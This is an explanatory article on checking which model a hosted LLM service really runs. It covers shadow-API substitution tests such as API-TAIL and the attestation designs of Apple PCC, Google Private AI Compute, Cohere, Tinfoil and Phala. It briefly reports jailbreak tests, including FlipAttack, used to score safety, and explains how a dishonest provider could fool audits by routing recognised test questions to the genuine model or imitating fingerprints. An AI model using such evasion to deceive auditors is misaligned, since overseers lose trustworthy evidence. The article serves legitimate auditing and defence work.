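Gemini-2.5-flash had the correct fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% on Google's interface. The team guesses that the services ran the genuine model but cut its reasoning short to save money. A client who checked only the model's identity would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

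The differences also distort safety research. The team sent harmful requests disguised by four known jailbreaks and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Under FlipAttack, which reverses the characters in a sentence, Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the three shadow versions about 0.67. A researcher who used a shadow API would have concluded that Gemini was considerably safer than it was. Under a different jailbreak, service A's GPT-5-mini scored higher than OpenAI's own, but the difference (0.04 against 0.02) is too small to mean much.

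### A cheaper model on one request in ten

A reseller who replaces every answer is comparatively easy to catch. One who replaces a tenth of them saves less money but runs a much smaller risk. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the resulting mixture as

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of answers from the genuine model, R that of the substitute, and ε the fraction of requests replaced. The mixture differs from P by only ε(R − P), and because D² is a squared distance, it shrinks by a factor of ε². For the coin toss, this means:

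| Cheaper model used for | Chance of "heads" | D² | Expected "heads" in 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | 70% | 0 | 140 |
| One request in ten | 68% | 0.0008 | 136 |
| Every request | 50% | 0.08 | 100 |

An honest service's count would typically vary by six or seven either way, so a count of 136 does not show cheating. A tester who wants an 80% chance of catching the cheat and accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest service needs about 35 requests if the reseller replaces every answer, but about 3,300 if it replaces a tenth of them. Both figures assume the tester knows the 70% figure exactly.

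A client can get around this by looking for individual answers that the genuine model would hardly ever give, instead of comparing averages. Suppose a quarter of the substitute's answers are ones the genuine model would never give. If 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them will reveal the substitution.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *API-TAIL*. They run their own copy of the advertised model and compute how much more surprising each word of an answer is, under that model, than the model's own choice would be on average. They add up these differences over the answer and divide by the standard deviation to get a score z. They then adjust for the service's temperature, which an honest provider may set as it likes and which shifts the scores of all the answers together. They flag the service if too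 many answers have z above 3. For short answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit is 7 in 200.

The limit comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that vary in temperature, system prompt, number format and repetition penalty. When the team left out the repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits. When the team included them, it flagged none of 26 legitimate services in more than 7% of audits.

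Mei and colleagues then simulated services that send a tenth of requests to a substitute model. They calibrated their versions of model equality testing and of a newer method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to tolerate the same legitimate configurations. With 200 requests, neither method caught any of the main substitutes, while API-TAIL caught between 33% and 100%, depending on the models and the length of the answers. API-TAIL did worst on the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With long answers, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests.

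API-TAIL needs the advertised model's weights, so clients can't use it for GPT or Claude. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions to test 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The paper chose questions that the genuine model usually gets right and cheaper models usually get wrong, following a method from *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model by facts at the edge of its knowledge.

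In simulations, the team detected the substitution in 94% of cases when the small Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a tenth of the requests for Opus 5. It never detected GPT-6 Luna answering a tenth of the requests for Astra, and detected it in only 4% of cases when Luna answered a quarter. These figures are optimistic because the team chose its questions using the same substitute models it tested.

Answers differed from the official ones at seven of the ten actual resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the other ten. The sample wasn't random, and the difference between the two price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, some results had changed. One reseller that had passed now sometimes gave wrong answers about recent events, such as saying that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, but at other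 times answered the same questions correctly. The service may have been sending some of its traffic to an older model, but Wu and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

### When the provider is the suspect

All these tests need a trustworthy reference. A client can use the developer's own interface to test a reseller, or a copy of the weights to test a hosted open model. A client who doubts OpenAI's own service for a closed OpenAI model has neither.

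A client can compare a service's current behavior with its past behavior. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to do this when an interface returns log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The client repeatedly requests a single token and averages the scores. This can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method would give clients some of the change detection that OpenAI's unstable fingerprint field does not provide, but it can't establish that the model was the advertised one to begin with.

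*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well existing tests catch a dishonest provider, including one that quantizes the model (rounds its weights to fewer bits) or mixes in a substitute at random. Text-based tests can expose a crude substitution if the client sends enough queries, but they miss subtle ones. Log probabilities carry more information, but they vary between runs of the same model, and in production this variation hides the substitution. The success of log probability tracking suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic about detecting changes over time, though not about identifying a model.

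A determined provider can also cheat on the test. If it recognises the questions, it can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

Cai and colleagues therefore turn to trusted execution environments. A hash of the weights changes completely if a provider alters a single bit, so a quantized or closely related model would fail the check even if its answers were similar. Mixing also becomes harder if each connection requires its own evidence, because a provider that diverts a tenth of connections to another machine must produce evidence from that machine as well. To divert requests after they reach the attested program, the provider would have to include code in it that an auditor could find.

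None of this helps the customers of a shadow API unless the developer takes part. The reseller doesn't have GPT-5's weights, so it could at most attest the program that forwards the requests.

### What outside tests reveal about each layer

| Layer | What a client can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Almost nothing | Patch level, debug settings, firmware |
| Serving software | Reduced reasoning, extra billed tokens, ignored restrictions | Logging, storage of prompts, most failures of isolation |
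| Model identity | Frequent substitution by a clearly different model | Rare substitution, close relatives, the exact weights |
| Safeguards | Changes in what the service refuses, some added instructions | Filters that the test questions never trigger |
| Test record | Whether published results can be reproduced today | Which configuration the developer tested |
| Organisational controls | Public facts, such as a company registration | Who can change the service or read its logs |

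Tests are quite good at detecting instructions added to a prompt. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With short answers, however, API-TAIL passed services that had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. A client who wants to detect both kinds of change would need more than one test, and a failed test alone would not show whether the provider had changed the model or only its instructions.

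Bills can offer another clue. For a request that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, two of the resellers that Wu and colleagues tested reported 4,416. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain this. At a third reseller with a similar surplus, changes in the account balance showed that the customer pays for the extra tokens. Responses from four resellers included requests to use a software tool, which the team's instructions had forbidden, so a client that runs such tools has to enforce its own restrictions.

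A client can also detect when safeguards become stricter. One reseller refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one. A missing safeguard is harder to detect, because a client would have to send the kind of request the safeguard is supposed to stop, which may get the client's account suspended.

Wu and colleagues state that their tests do not assess whether a reseller keeps conversations, misuses credentials or patches its software. A service can fail on all three and still give perfect answers. When the clinic's operator added the line that copied every prompt to a disk, the answers did not change, so a model equality test would have given the same result before and after.

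## Private cloud inference at Apple and Google

In 2024 Apple announced a cloud service that gives users' devices evidence of what its servers are running, partly to guard against changes like the clinic operator's. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the example of a new version of an AI service that adds logging and accidentally records sensitive data, which outside researchers would have no way to notice.

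Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers iPhone, iPad and Mac requests that are too demanding for a model on the device. Apple prefers end-to-end encryption for its most sensitive services, in which the servers pass on text they can't read. But a server that runs a model has to read the request, so users need some other reason to believe that no one else will see the text. Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

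### What an iPhone checks before it sends a request

1. The device prepares the request, which consists of the prompt, the model it wants and some settings. It also prepares metadata with just enough information to find the right model, and a single-use credential that authorises the request without identifying the user.
2. The traffic passes through a relay that another company operates, which hides the device's network address from Apple.
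3. Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers, replies with a small set of servers ("nodes") that are probably free.
4. For each node, the device checks a certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and the signed measurements of the node's software. The measurements must match a release in Apple's public transparency log.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it.
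6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The node's private key cannot leave its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, so the relay and the load balancer cannot read the request they handle. An attacker who presents a copy of a sound node's evidence still cannot read the request, because only the sound node can use the key.

The credential in step 1 relies on a blind signature. The device picks a number m and a random number r, and sends Apple m · rᵉ, where e belongs to Apple's public key. Apple signs by raising this to its private exponent d:

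(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod n),

where n is also part of the public key. The device divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on a number that Apple has never seen. When the credential comes back with a request, Apple can confirm that it signed it, but not for whom.

This anonymity limits the damage if attestation fails. An attacker who takes over one node, perhaps by tampering with its hardware, can't steer a particular person's requests to it. Suppose PCC had 10,000 nodes and each device encrypted its request for 20 of them (both figures are invented). With one node, the attacker could decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. The attacker would need more than 50 nodes to have a 10% chance of reading any given request, and taking over that many would be much harder to hide than taking over one.

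### Five requirements and a public log

Apple set five requirements for PCC.

| Requirement | Meaning | How Apple's own servers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | The node deletes data after each request, and picks new disk encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | The protections are technical and don't depend on outside components | Load balancers never hold the keys to requests |
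| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff can't get around the protections, even during an outage | Nodes have no remote shell, debugger or general logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one user without a broad attack on the system | Anonymous credentials, the relay and small sets of nodes |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check the promises, and check that the live service runs the software they examined | The transparency log and published software |

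A phone can't test the first four itself. It can verify that a node runs a release in the log, and researchers can check whether that release retains data or has a backdoor.

Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of four releases, the top of the tree is

R = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that release c is in the log, a server supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The device combines them with c and checks that the result is R. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. R changes whenever Apple adds a release, so researchers also ask for proof that the new tree still contains the old one. Apple could not produce this proof if it had deleted or altered an earlier entry.

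The log holds only measurements. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. So for up to three months, phones may send requests to a release that nobody outside Apple has examined.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes every production release of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as compiled code, including firmware that it encrypts in its other products. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the programs and start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has also released source code for some components, including the program on the user's device that enforces the check against the log. SecurityWeek reports that Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for flaws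 that undermine PCC's protections.

The undated essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that Apple doesn't have fully reproducible builds, so researchers can't confirm that the published source code produces the program on the servers. The log does tie the servers to the published compiled code, which researchers can reverse-engineer, though this is slower and more error-prone than reading source code. The essay reports that the security firm Trail of Bits rated the same problem in Meta's private AI service as high severity.

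Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, used Apple's research environment to find a serious vulnerability in the program that sets up a PCC node at start-up, and received $150,000 for it. The flaw, which Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described in July 2026, let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect telemetry, including data about inference, to an outside server. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, likewise describes the redirected data as linked to AI requests, which does not necessarily mean the prompts themselves.

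Users could not have learned of the flaw from the check against the log, because the flaw was part of an approved release. Selmanaj found it because Apple lets outsiders run its server software.

### PCC on Google Cloud

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run in Google's data centres, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. Apple had built its new models with technology behind Google's Gemini, and wanted NVIDIA GPUs for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use.

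Apple designs the processor for its own servers, writes the operating system and oversees manufacturing. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and several of its teams check the server again on arrival, with an outside observer present. In Google's data centres, companies other than Apple make the chips and run the buildings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements and describes new ways to meet them.

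| Task | On Apple's own servers | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate and measure the serving software | Secure Boot and the Secure Enclave | Intel TDX |
| Protect data during the model's arithmetic | Apple's own chip | NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode |
| Establish that the host machine started properly | Secure Boot | Google's Titan chip |
| Keep doctored machines out of the fleet | Apple's inspections and certificates | Append-only ledger of the hardware |
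| Limit the damage from one compromised root of trust | Inspections and anonymous requests | At least two independent roots for the most sensitive components |

TDX supplies the CPU evidence needed to attest a hosted model, and NVIDIA's confidential mode supplies the GPU evidence. NVIDIA says the GPUs are its Blackwell models.

Titan addresses a weakness of that combination. Intel designed TDX to withstand a hostile host, so TDX's evidence need not cover the host. Apple does not rely on this alone, because someone who controls the host could still try side-channel attacks. It therefore requires all software, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the applications, to be open to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Titan provides a root of trust for the boot process and the hardware platform, and that Apple and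 Google built an open-source host stack so that outsiders could inspect it.

The ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so a genuine Intel processor on an attacker's premises can produce valid evidence. The ledger helps if devices accept only listed machines, because the attacker then has to get the server listed, and the entry can't be removed afterwards. It can't reveal later tampering with a listed machine.

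Apple requires two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. With a single root, anyone who stole or extracted the right signing key could vouch for malicious software. If each of two roots had a 5% chance of compromise in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both being compromised that year would be 0.25%. In practice the failures aren't fully independent, since the chips may sit in the same server, where one person with physical access could attack both. Apple doesn't specify in its announcement which vendors it pairs. If it paired Intel with Google's Titan, for example, Google could not forge the evidence on its own.

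Google Cloud's other customers can now get third-party attestation as well. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) describes a service in which DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, independently attests machines and workloads in Google's cloud.

Apple announced the Google Cloud version as a summer preview that would gradually gain its full protections. It promised to publish all the compiled code and to give researchers tools and access to live nodes in a research mode. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the updated security guide and research documentation would follow later in the year, and that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside the Google Cloud version. Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses. Until the code and the guide are published, researchers can check less of PCC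 on Google Cloud than of PCC on Apple's servers, and users have to rely more on the two companies' descriptions.

### How Google's Private AI Compute differs

Google makes much the same promise for Private AI Compute as Apple does for its system, that nobody but the user can access personal data, "not even Google". *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief that Google released with the launch, describes two kinds of protected server. One kind receives and routes requests in TEEs on AMD processors. The other runs the Gemini models on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

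The TPUs have what Google calls a hardened platform instead of a standard TEE. Administrators can't open a shell on it, it runs only approved software, and its attestation evidence is rooted in Google's own Titan chip. Google describes the protection as comparable to a typical TEE's. A user who doubts this has few independent ways to check it, because Google makes the accelerator, its root of trust and the model.

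The larger difference lies in who checks the evidence. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, trace the chain of trust:

1. The phone's software contains a public key for Google's front-end server and encrypts its data accordingly.
2. The matching private key sits in Keystore, another Google service, which decrypts on the front end's behalf only if the front end presents a signed token.
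3. Borg Prime, the system that manages all the jobs on Google's network, issues the token after checking the front end's attestation evidence.
4. The servers behind the front end also get tokens from Borg Prime, and use them to identify themselves to one another.

According to Google's brief, the checks compare each server's evidence with "internal reference values". In RFC 9334's terms, Google is the attester, the verifier and the reference value provider, and the phone is a relying party that does not observe the comparison. An iPhone matches measurements against a public list, while a Pixel relies on a working key as evidence that Google has done the matching.

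Google protects users' anonymity much as Apple does, with blind signatures and relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. Anderson and colleagues note that Google and a relay operator could together link requests to users, by choice or under a court order.

### NCC Group's 100 days

Ten consultants worked on the review, mostly between April and September 2025.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
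| Cryptography of the phone's connection, and attestation between servers | 20 |
| Front-end code, relay, transparency log and limits on outgoing data | 44 |
| Public report | 15 |

The review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. The consultants considered the hardened TPU platform as part of the architecture but did not examine it in detail. The review therefore gives the least assurance about the hardware that Google's claim depends on most.

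Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four were low risk and four were for information only. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory and make the service unavailable. The third might let someone inside Google identify users by timing. If only one phone obtains a credential shortly before a request arrives, the request probably came from that phone. Google replied that such matching is difficult because so many people use the system at once.

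The report lists all 11 findings as "reported" and none as fixed. Google said it was working on the two memory problems. The consultants understood that Google was designing a fix for the connection protocol, which did not verify a complete record of its own messages. They also found that a tool for checking Google's log repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a false confirmation. Google later said it had corrected this.

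The consultants had to take Google's word on some points. They lacked permission to look at crash reports, so Google crashed three programs during a screen-sharing session to show that none saved its memory. They reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services only lightly, and sometimes had to guess which file described a service.

Their overall conclusion was favourable. A rogue administrator should not be able to read user data, but Google as an organisation could. For instance, it could have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified front end that copies requests elsewhere. They call this power unavoidable because the chip's designer can always build in a leak, and known methods of computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a modern model.

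That argument is sound for chips, including Apple's, but weaker for the fraudulent token, which requires only a software change. If phones connected only to front ends whose measurements were in a public log, Google could still deploy the modified program, but it would have to list it where researchers could find it.

### Whether outsiders can check Google's reference values

In November 2025, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify whether someone had compromised a component of its private cloud, according to Anderson and colleagues. Google published hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before using them, which let anyone see that a program had changed but not examine the program itself. The auditors' instructions also didn't explain how to validate the keys that sign approved software, so anyone who followed them would have accepted a signature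 from an attacker's key. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, still described Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that in September 2026 Google published an updated brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices "will be able to" verify the software before they send personal data. That would bring Google close to Apple's design, but it is unclear from the wording whether phones already make this check. A public record of the software also doesn't by itself show which values Borg Prime uses when it issues tokens. Outsiders can therefore verify more than they could in 2025, but they probably can't verify the whole chain yet.

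The check will soon matter more. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced persistent memory for a service that had until then erased everything after each task. Google will store the memory encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices, and a TEE will decrypt it while answering a request. An attacker who compromised that TEE could obtain the latest prompt and any stored context the request needed.

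Google has also introduced TPU hardware with more conventional protection. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reported in November that the TPU 8tx, which uses AMD host processors, is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. This means that AMD, a company independent of Google, vouches for part of the machine. Key security details remain unpublished, and neither article connects the system to Private AI Compute.

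### Why these services could offer attestation first

Apple writes the software on both ends of the connection. When it releases a new version for its servers, it adds the measurements to the log, and hundreds of millions of devices already contain the program that checks them. Customers don't have to install a verifier, follow firmware updates or decide what to do about a mismatch. Customers who use a model through a provider's API write their own client programs, most of which check only an ordinary certificate. Companies that sell attested inference to these customers have to supply the verifier as well.

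A drawback of this control is that users must trust Apple's phone software to perform the check that is supposed to make trusting Apple's servers unnecessary. The check is still useful because researchers can examine the phone software too, and a company that wanted to spy on one customer would have to alter both the phone and server software without anyone noticing.

Apple's control of its fleet also helps. Its nodes run a hardened, purpose-built operating system, and a node with unlisted software gets no requests, so Apple has a strong reason to keep the number of configurations small. OpenAI's fingerprints suggest a more varied service, which would be far harder to list and inspect.

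Apple and Google promise only that requests stay private. This promise also suits attestation, because an expert can find out whether a server keeps prompts by reading its code. A promise that the model is safe couldn't be checked the same way, since experts can't tell whether a model is safe by reading its weights.

| Layer | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The device checks the node's certificate and evidence | Google checks the evidence internally |
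| Serving software | The device compares measurements with a public log | Google compares them with internal values and publishes hashes |
| Model identity | The node protects the model files against changes, but the public log is described as covering code | Google approves the model-serving software, but the user gets no hash of the weights |
| Safeguards | No separate evidence | Google attests the servers that filter answers, for its own use |
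| Test record | None | None |
| Organisational controls | Outside audit and hardware inspections | NCC Group's review of access rules |

Apple commissioned an independent audit of its organisational controls over the system that provisions PCC nodes. The audit produced a SOC 3 report, a version of the SOC 2 report written for the public.

Google's design has some of what it would need to provide evidence about safeguards. Before an answer returns to the phone, a group of servers called the AI Safety Modules filters it, checking for policy violations and copyrighted text. These servers run in TEEs, and the other servers verify their identity before sending them anything. Google could in principle publish the filter's measurement and sign a statement that the filter had examined a particular answer. The phone gets no such statement, and Google uses the TEEs here to keep the text private while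 the filter checks it.

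## Attested inference sold through an API: Cohere, Tinfoil and Phala

Several smaller providers already sell attested inference to developers, but rely on customers to use the verifiers they supply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists Chutes, NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Tinfoil and Venice among those that run models in TEEs in production. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since the survey puts the slowdown from encrypting the link between CPU and GPU at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

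Cohere, Tinfoil and Phala document in detail the attestation evidence a customer can request, but their documentation doesn't show how well the attestation works. Outsiders who tested services of this kind found weaknesses.

### Cohere's proxy on the customer's side

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, a service that gives each customer dedicated servers. It now offers an encrypted version in beta. Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

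The customer runs a small program, the proxy, on its own machines. Applications send the proxy ordinary API requests, and the proxy does the checking and encryption. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the path of a request:

1. The server starts in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The platform measures the firmware, kernel, settings and inference software.
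2. The virtual machine generates a key pair for Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that lets intermediaries forward a request without reading it. The public key goes into the attestation evidence.
3. The proxy fetches the key, checks the evidence and confirms that the two belong together.
4. The proxy encrypts the request with that key and sends it through Cohere's load balancer.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

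Step 3 depends on the processor. On AMD machines, Cohere uses the background-check pattern, in which the proxy examines the raw evidence itself. On Intel machines, it uses the passport pattern, in which Intel's Trust Authority examines the evidence and issues a token that the proxy checks. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* gives the details.

| Item | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| First firmware to run | Launch measurement | Registers MRTD and RTMR0 |
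| Kernel and operating system | Registers PCR4, PCR9 and PCR11 | Registers RTMR1 and RTMR2 |
| Inference software and settings | PCR8, through a policy on what may run | Register RTMR3 |
| GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA's service compares them with approved values | The same |
| Platform's patch level | Must reach the policy's minimum | An old version causes a warning |
| Freshness | The proxy's own nonce | The token expires after a few minutes |

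An Intel server that lacks the latest security fixes can therefore still pass. Cohere recommends reviewing the warning for sensitive workloads, so a customer like the clinic has to read the result as well as run the proxy.

A separate weakness of the AMD machines is that customers must rely on the cloud provider's firmware to keep accurate records, although Cohere tells them they needn't trust the provider. These machines run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the processor measures only Azure's start-up firmware. That firmware runs a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, which records whatever loads afterwards. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some of the platform's firmware is closed-source.

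Model identity is less clear. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. But the fields Cohere lists don't include a separate hash of the weights, which a customer would need to check that the running weights are the ones somebody tested.

The proxy takes its approved measurements from signed releases in a public repository, and on AMD it also requires each release to appear in a public transparency log. If Cohere wanted to add the clinic operator's logging line, it would have to publish a release that approves the altered software. The proxy would accept that release, so someone has to read the code behind each release to catch such a change. Cohere's documentation describes that code as open source and reproducible, but Kerner reported in September 2026 that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving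 stack.

Each response also carries an attestation certificate that the customer can keep for an audit. The green shield in Cohere's web app is only a status display, and Cohere warns that nothing ties it to the customer's connection.

Cohere's security model does not fully protect against side-channel attacks, attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware, observation of traffic patterns, or loss of service. An observer can see when a customer sends a request, how large it is and which model it is for. Cohere or the cloud provider can stop the machine at any time.

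### Tinfoil's hash tree over the weights

Tinfoil, which serves open-weight models, does publish a hash for the weights. The weights load after the boot measurements, so including their hash in the evidence takes some engineering. Tinfoil (2026) considered building the weights into the machine's image, but it wanted to use one image for many models, and some models are very large (Kimi K2 takes up 554 GB).

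Tinfoil's tool Modelwrap checks every piece of the weights each time the server reads it. The operator controls the disk, and could otherwise swap the files after a one-time check at download and before the server reads them. Modelwrap divides the files into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a hash tree over them, like the one in Apple's transparency log. The root of the tree goes into the measured configuration. The Linux feature dm-verity, which Android phones use to protect their system files, then compares each block with the tree.

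A tree with four blocks is small enough to work by hand. Let each block be a four-digit number, and let its hash H be the remainder after division by 97, written with two digits:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4120 | 0935 | 2750 | 6004 |
| Hash | 46 | 62 | 34 | 87 |

To hash a pair, write the two hashes side by side and divide again:

H(46 ‖ 62) = 4662 mod 97 = 06

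H(34 ‖ 87) = 3487 mod 97 = 92

root = H(06 ‖ 92) = 0692 mod 97 = 13

The root, 13, goes into the measured configuration. The other six hashes are stored on the disk beside the weights, where the operator can alter them. Suppose the operator changes block 3 from 2750 to 2751, which changes its hash to 35. Where the check fails depends on how many of the stored hashes the operator also changes.

| What the operator alters on the disk | Where the check of block 3 fails |
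|---|---|
| Block 3 only | Block 3 gives 35, but the disk lists 34 |
| Block 3 and its hash | The pair gives 95, but the disk lists 92 |
| Block 3, its hash and the pair's hash | The root comes out as 16, but the configuration lists 13 |

In each case Linux returns an error instead of the block, and the server can't load the model. If the operator also wrote 16 into the configuration, the machine's measurement would change and a client would refuse to connect, as the clinic did on Tuesday.

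Division by 97 is easy to cheat, since 2847 has the same remainder as 2750, so Modelwrap uses SHA-256 instead.

In the real format, which Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) specifies, one 4,096-byte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes each. Every layer of the tree is therefore 1/128 the size of the layer below it, and the whole tree adds

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127,

or about 0.8%, to the size of the model. Tinfoil measured the same figure. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Its files fill 15,277,999 blocks, which need only four layers of hash blocks above them, so Linux can check any block by computing at most five hashes.

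Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes how the root reaches the client. Tinfoil writes the root into a public configuration file and puts the file's hash on the Linux kernel's command line. The CPU's measurement covers that command line, and Tinfoil records the expected measurement in a public log. The configuration file also gives the inference program's hash and start-up options, so Tinfoil couldn't secretly make the program round the weights to fewer bits when loading them.

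Anyone can check the root by downloading the same version of the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and running Modelwrap on it. For a secret model, the owner can compute the root privately and encrypt the disk so that only an attested machine gets the key. Customers can then verify that the model hasn't changed, but not which model it is.

Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the tree for Kimi K2, but it has to do this only once per version. Reading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the check, but the server normally reads the model only when it starts. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the GPU's confidential mode has to protect them because dm-verity no longer does.

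Tinfoil's customers share its servers, so a client connects through a router, which runs in its own TEE and verifies the model servers. The router's measured code fixes which public repository describes each model, and the router accepts a server if its measurement matches the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights, and a client that checked only the router would not detect the change. The change would still appear in the public log. The router also lists the releases it accepts, and a client can compare these with the weights it expects.

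The router also counts the tokens for billing. Because its code is open and measured, clients have some protection against being charged for invented reasoning tokens, which would violate service integrity as Zhou and colleagues define it. However, closed-source software outside the TEE still calculates the bill from those counts.

### Phala's claims: asserted, refuted or unknown

Phala runs a gateway that forwards requests to TEEs at several providers. Because the providers' evidence varies, Phala reports separately what it could and couldn't establish about each one.

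According to Phala's *Attestation report*, a client first asks for evidence about the gateway itself by sending a 32-byte nonce, and gets back a hardware-signed quote that covers the nonce and the gateway's public keys. After each answer, the client can fetch a receipt, a signed record of that request and response. Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* lists the receipt's contents: hashes of the exact request and response, the outcome of the gateway's check on the provider, and the number of a "session", a longer record with the provider's evidence and a set of claims. The session's number is the hash of its content, so nobody can alter the record without changing the number.

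Phala's *TCB and Claims* explains that each claim has one of three values. "Asserted" means that evidence supports the claim, "refuted" that evidence contradicts it, and "unknown" that the gateway didn't establish it either way. The claims cover the following points, shown here with invented values for the clinic's provider:

| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| The CPU's TEE is genuine and tied to the connection | asserted |
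| The platform's security patches are current | refuted |
| The operating system matches reviewed source or known measurements | asserted |
| The serving software matches reviewed source or a known build | unknown |
| The GPU's evidence is valid and fresh | asserted |
| The weights and their number format have a reviewed origin | unknown |

If the only values were "true" and "false", the gateway would have to report missing evidence about patches as either a pass or a failure. Phala lets the client decide whether to accept an outdated platform. Every claim also names its source, because a claim the gateway verified in a hardware quote deserves more trust than one the provider only published.

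Phala warns against reading "GPU asserted" as confirmation of the model, as the clinic might. GPU attestation by itself does not prove which weights or serving software are in use, or even that the GPU belongs to the attested CPU. Phala writes that the origin of the weights is "not generally proven". A receipt can therefore be valid while the model's identity still depends on a name that the provider supplied.

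Phala's *Trust Boundary* adds that ordinary client programs check none of this evidence. A customer has to install Phala's verification library or a local proxy, and save the receipts, which Phala doesn't promise to keep.

In an independent check, Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, found more basic problems with a gateway that Phala operates for Venice. The gateway ran a development version of its operating system and built its own program at start-up, partly from stored files, instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. The attestation didn't show whether the operator had installed a key for remote administration. On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the check on the next machine but did not stop if the check failed. Bednar still considers the attestation better evidence than a promise not to keep logs.

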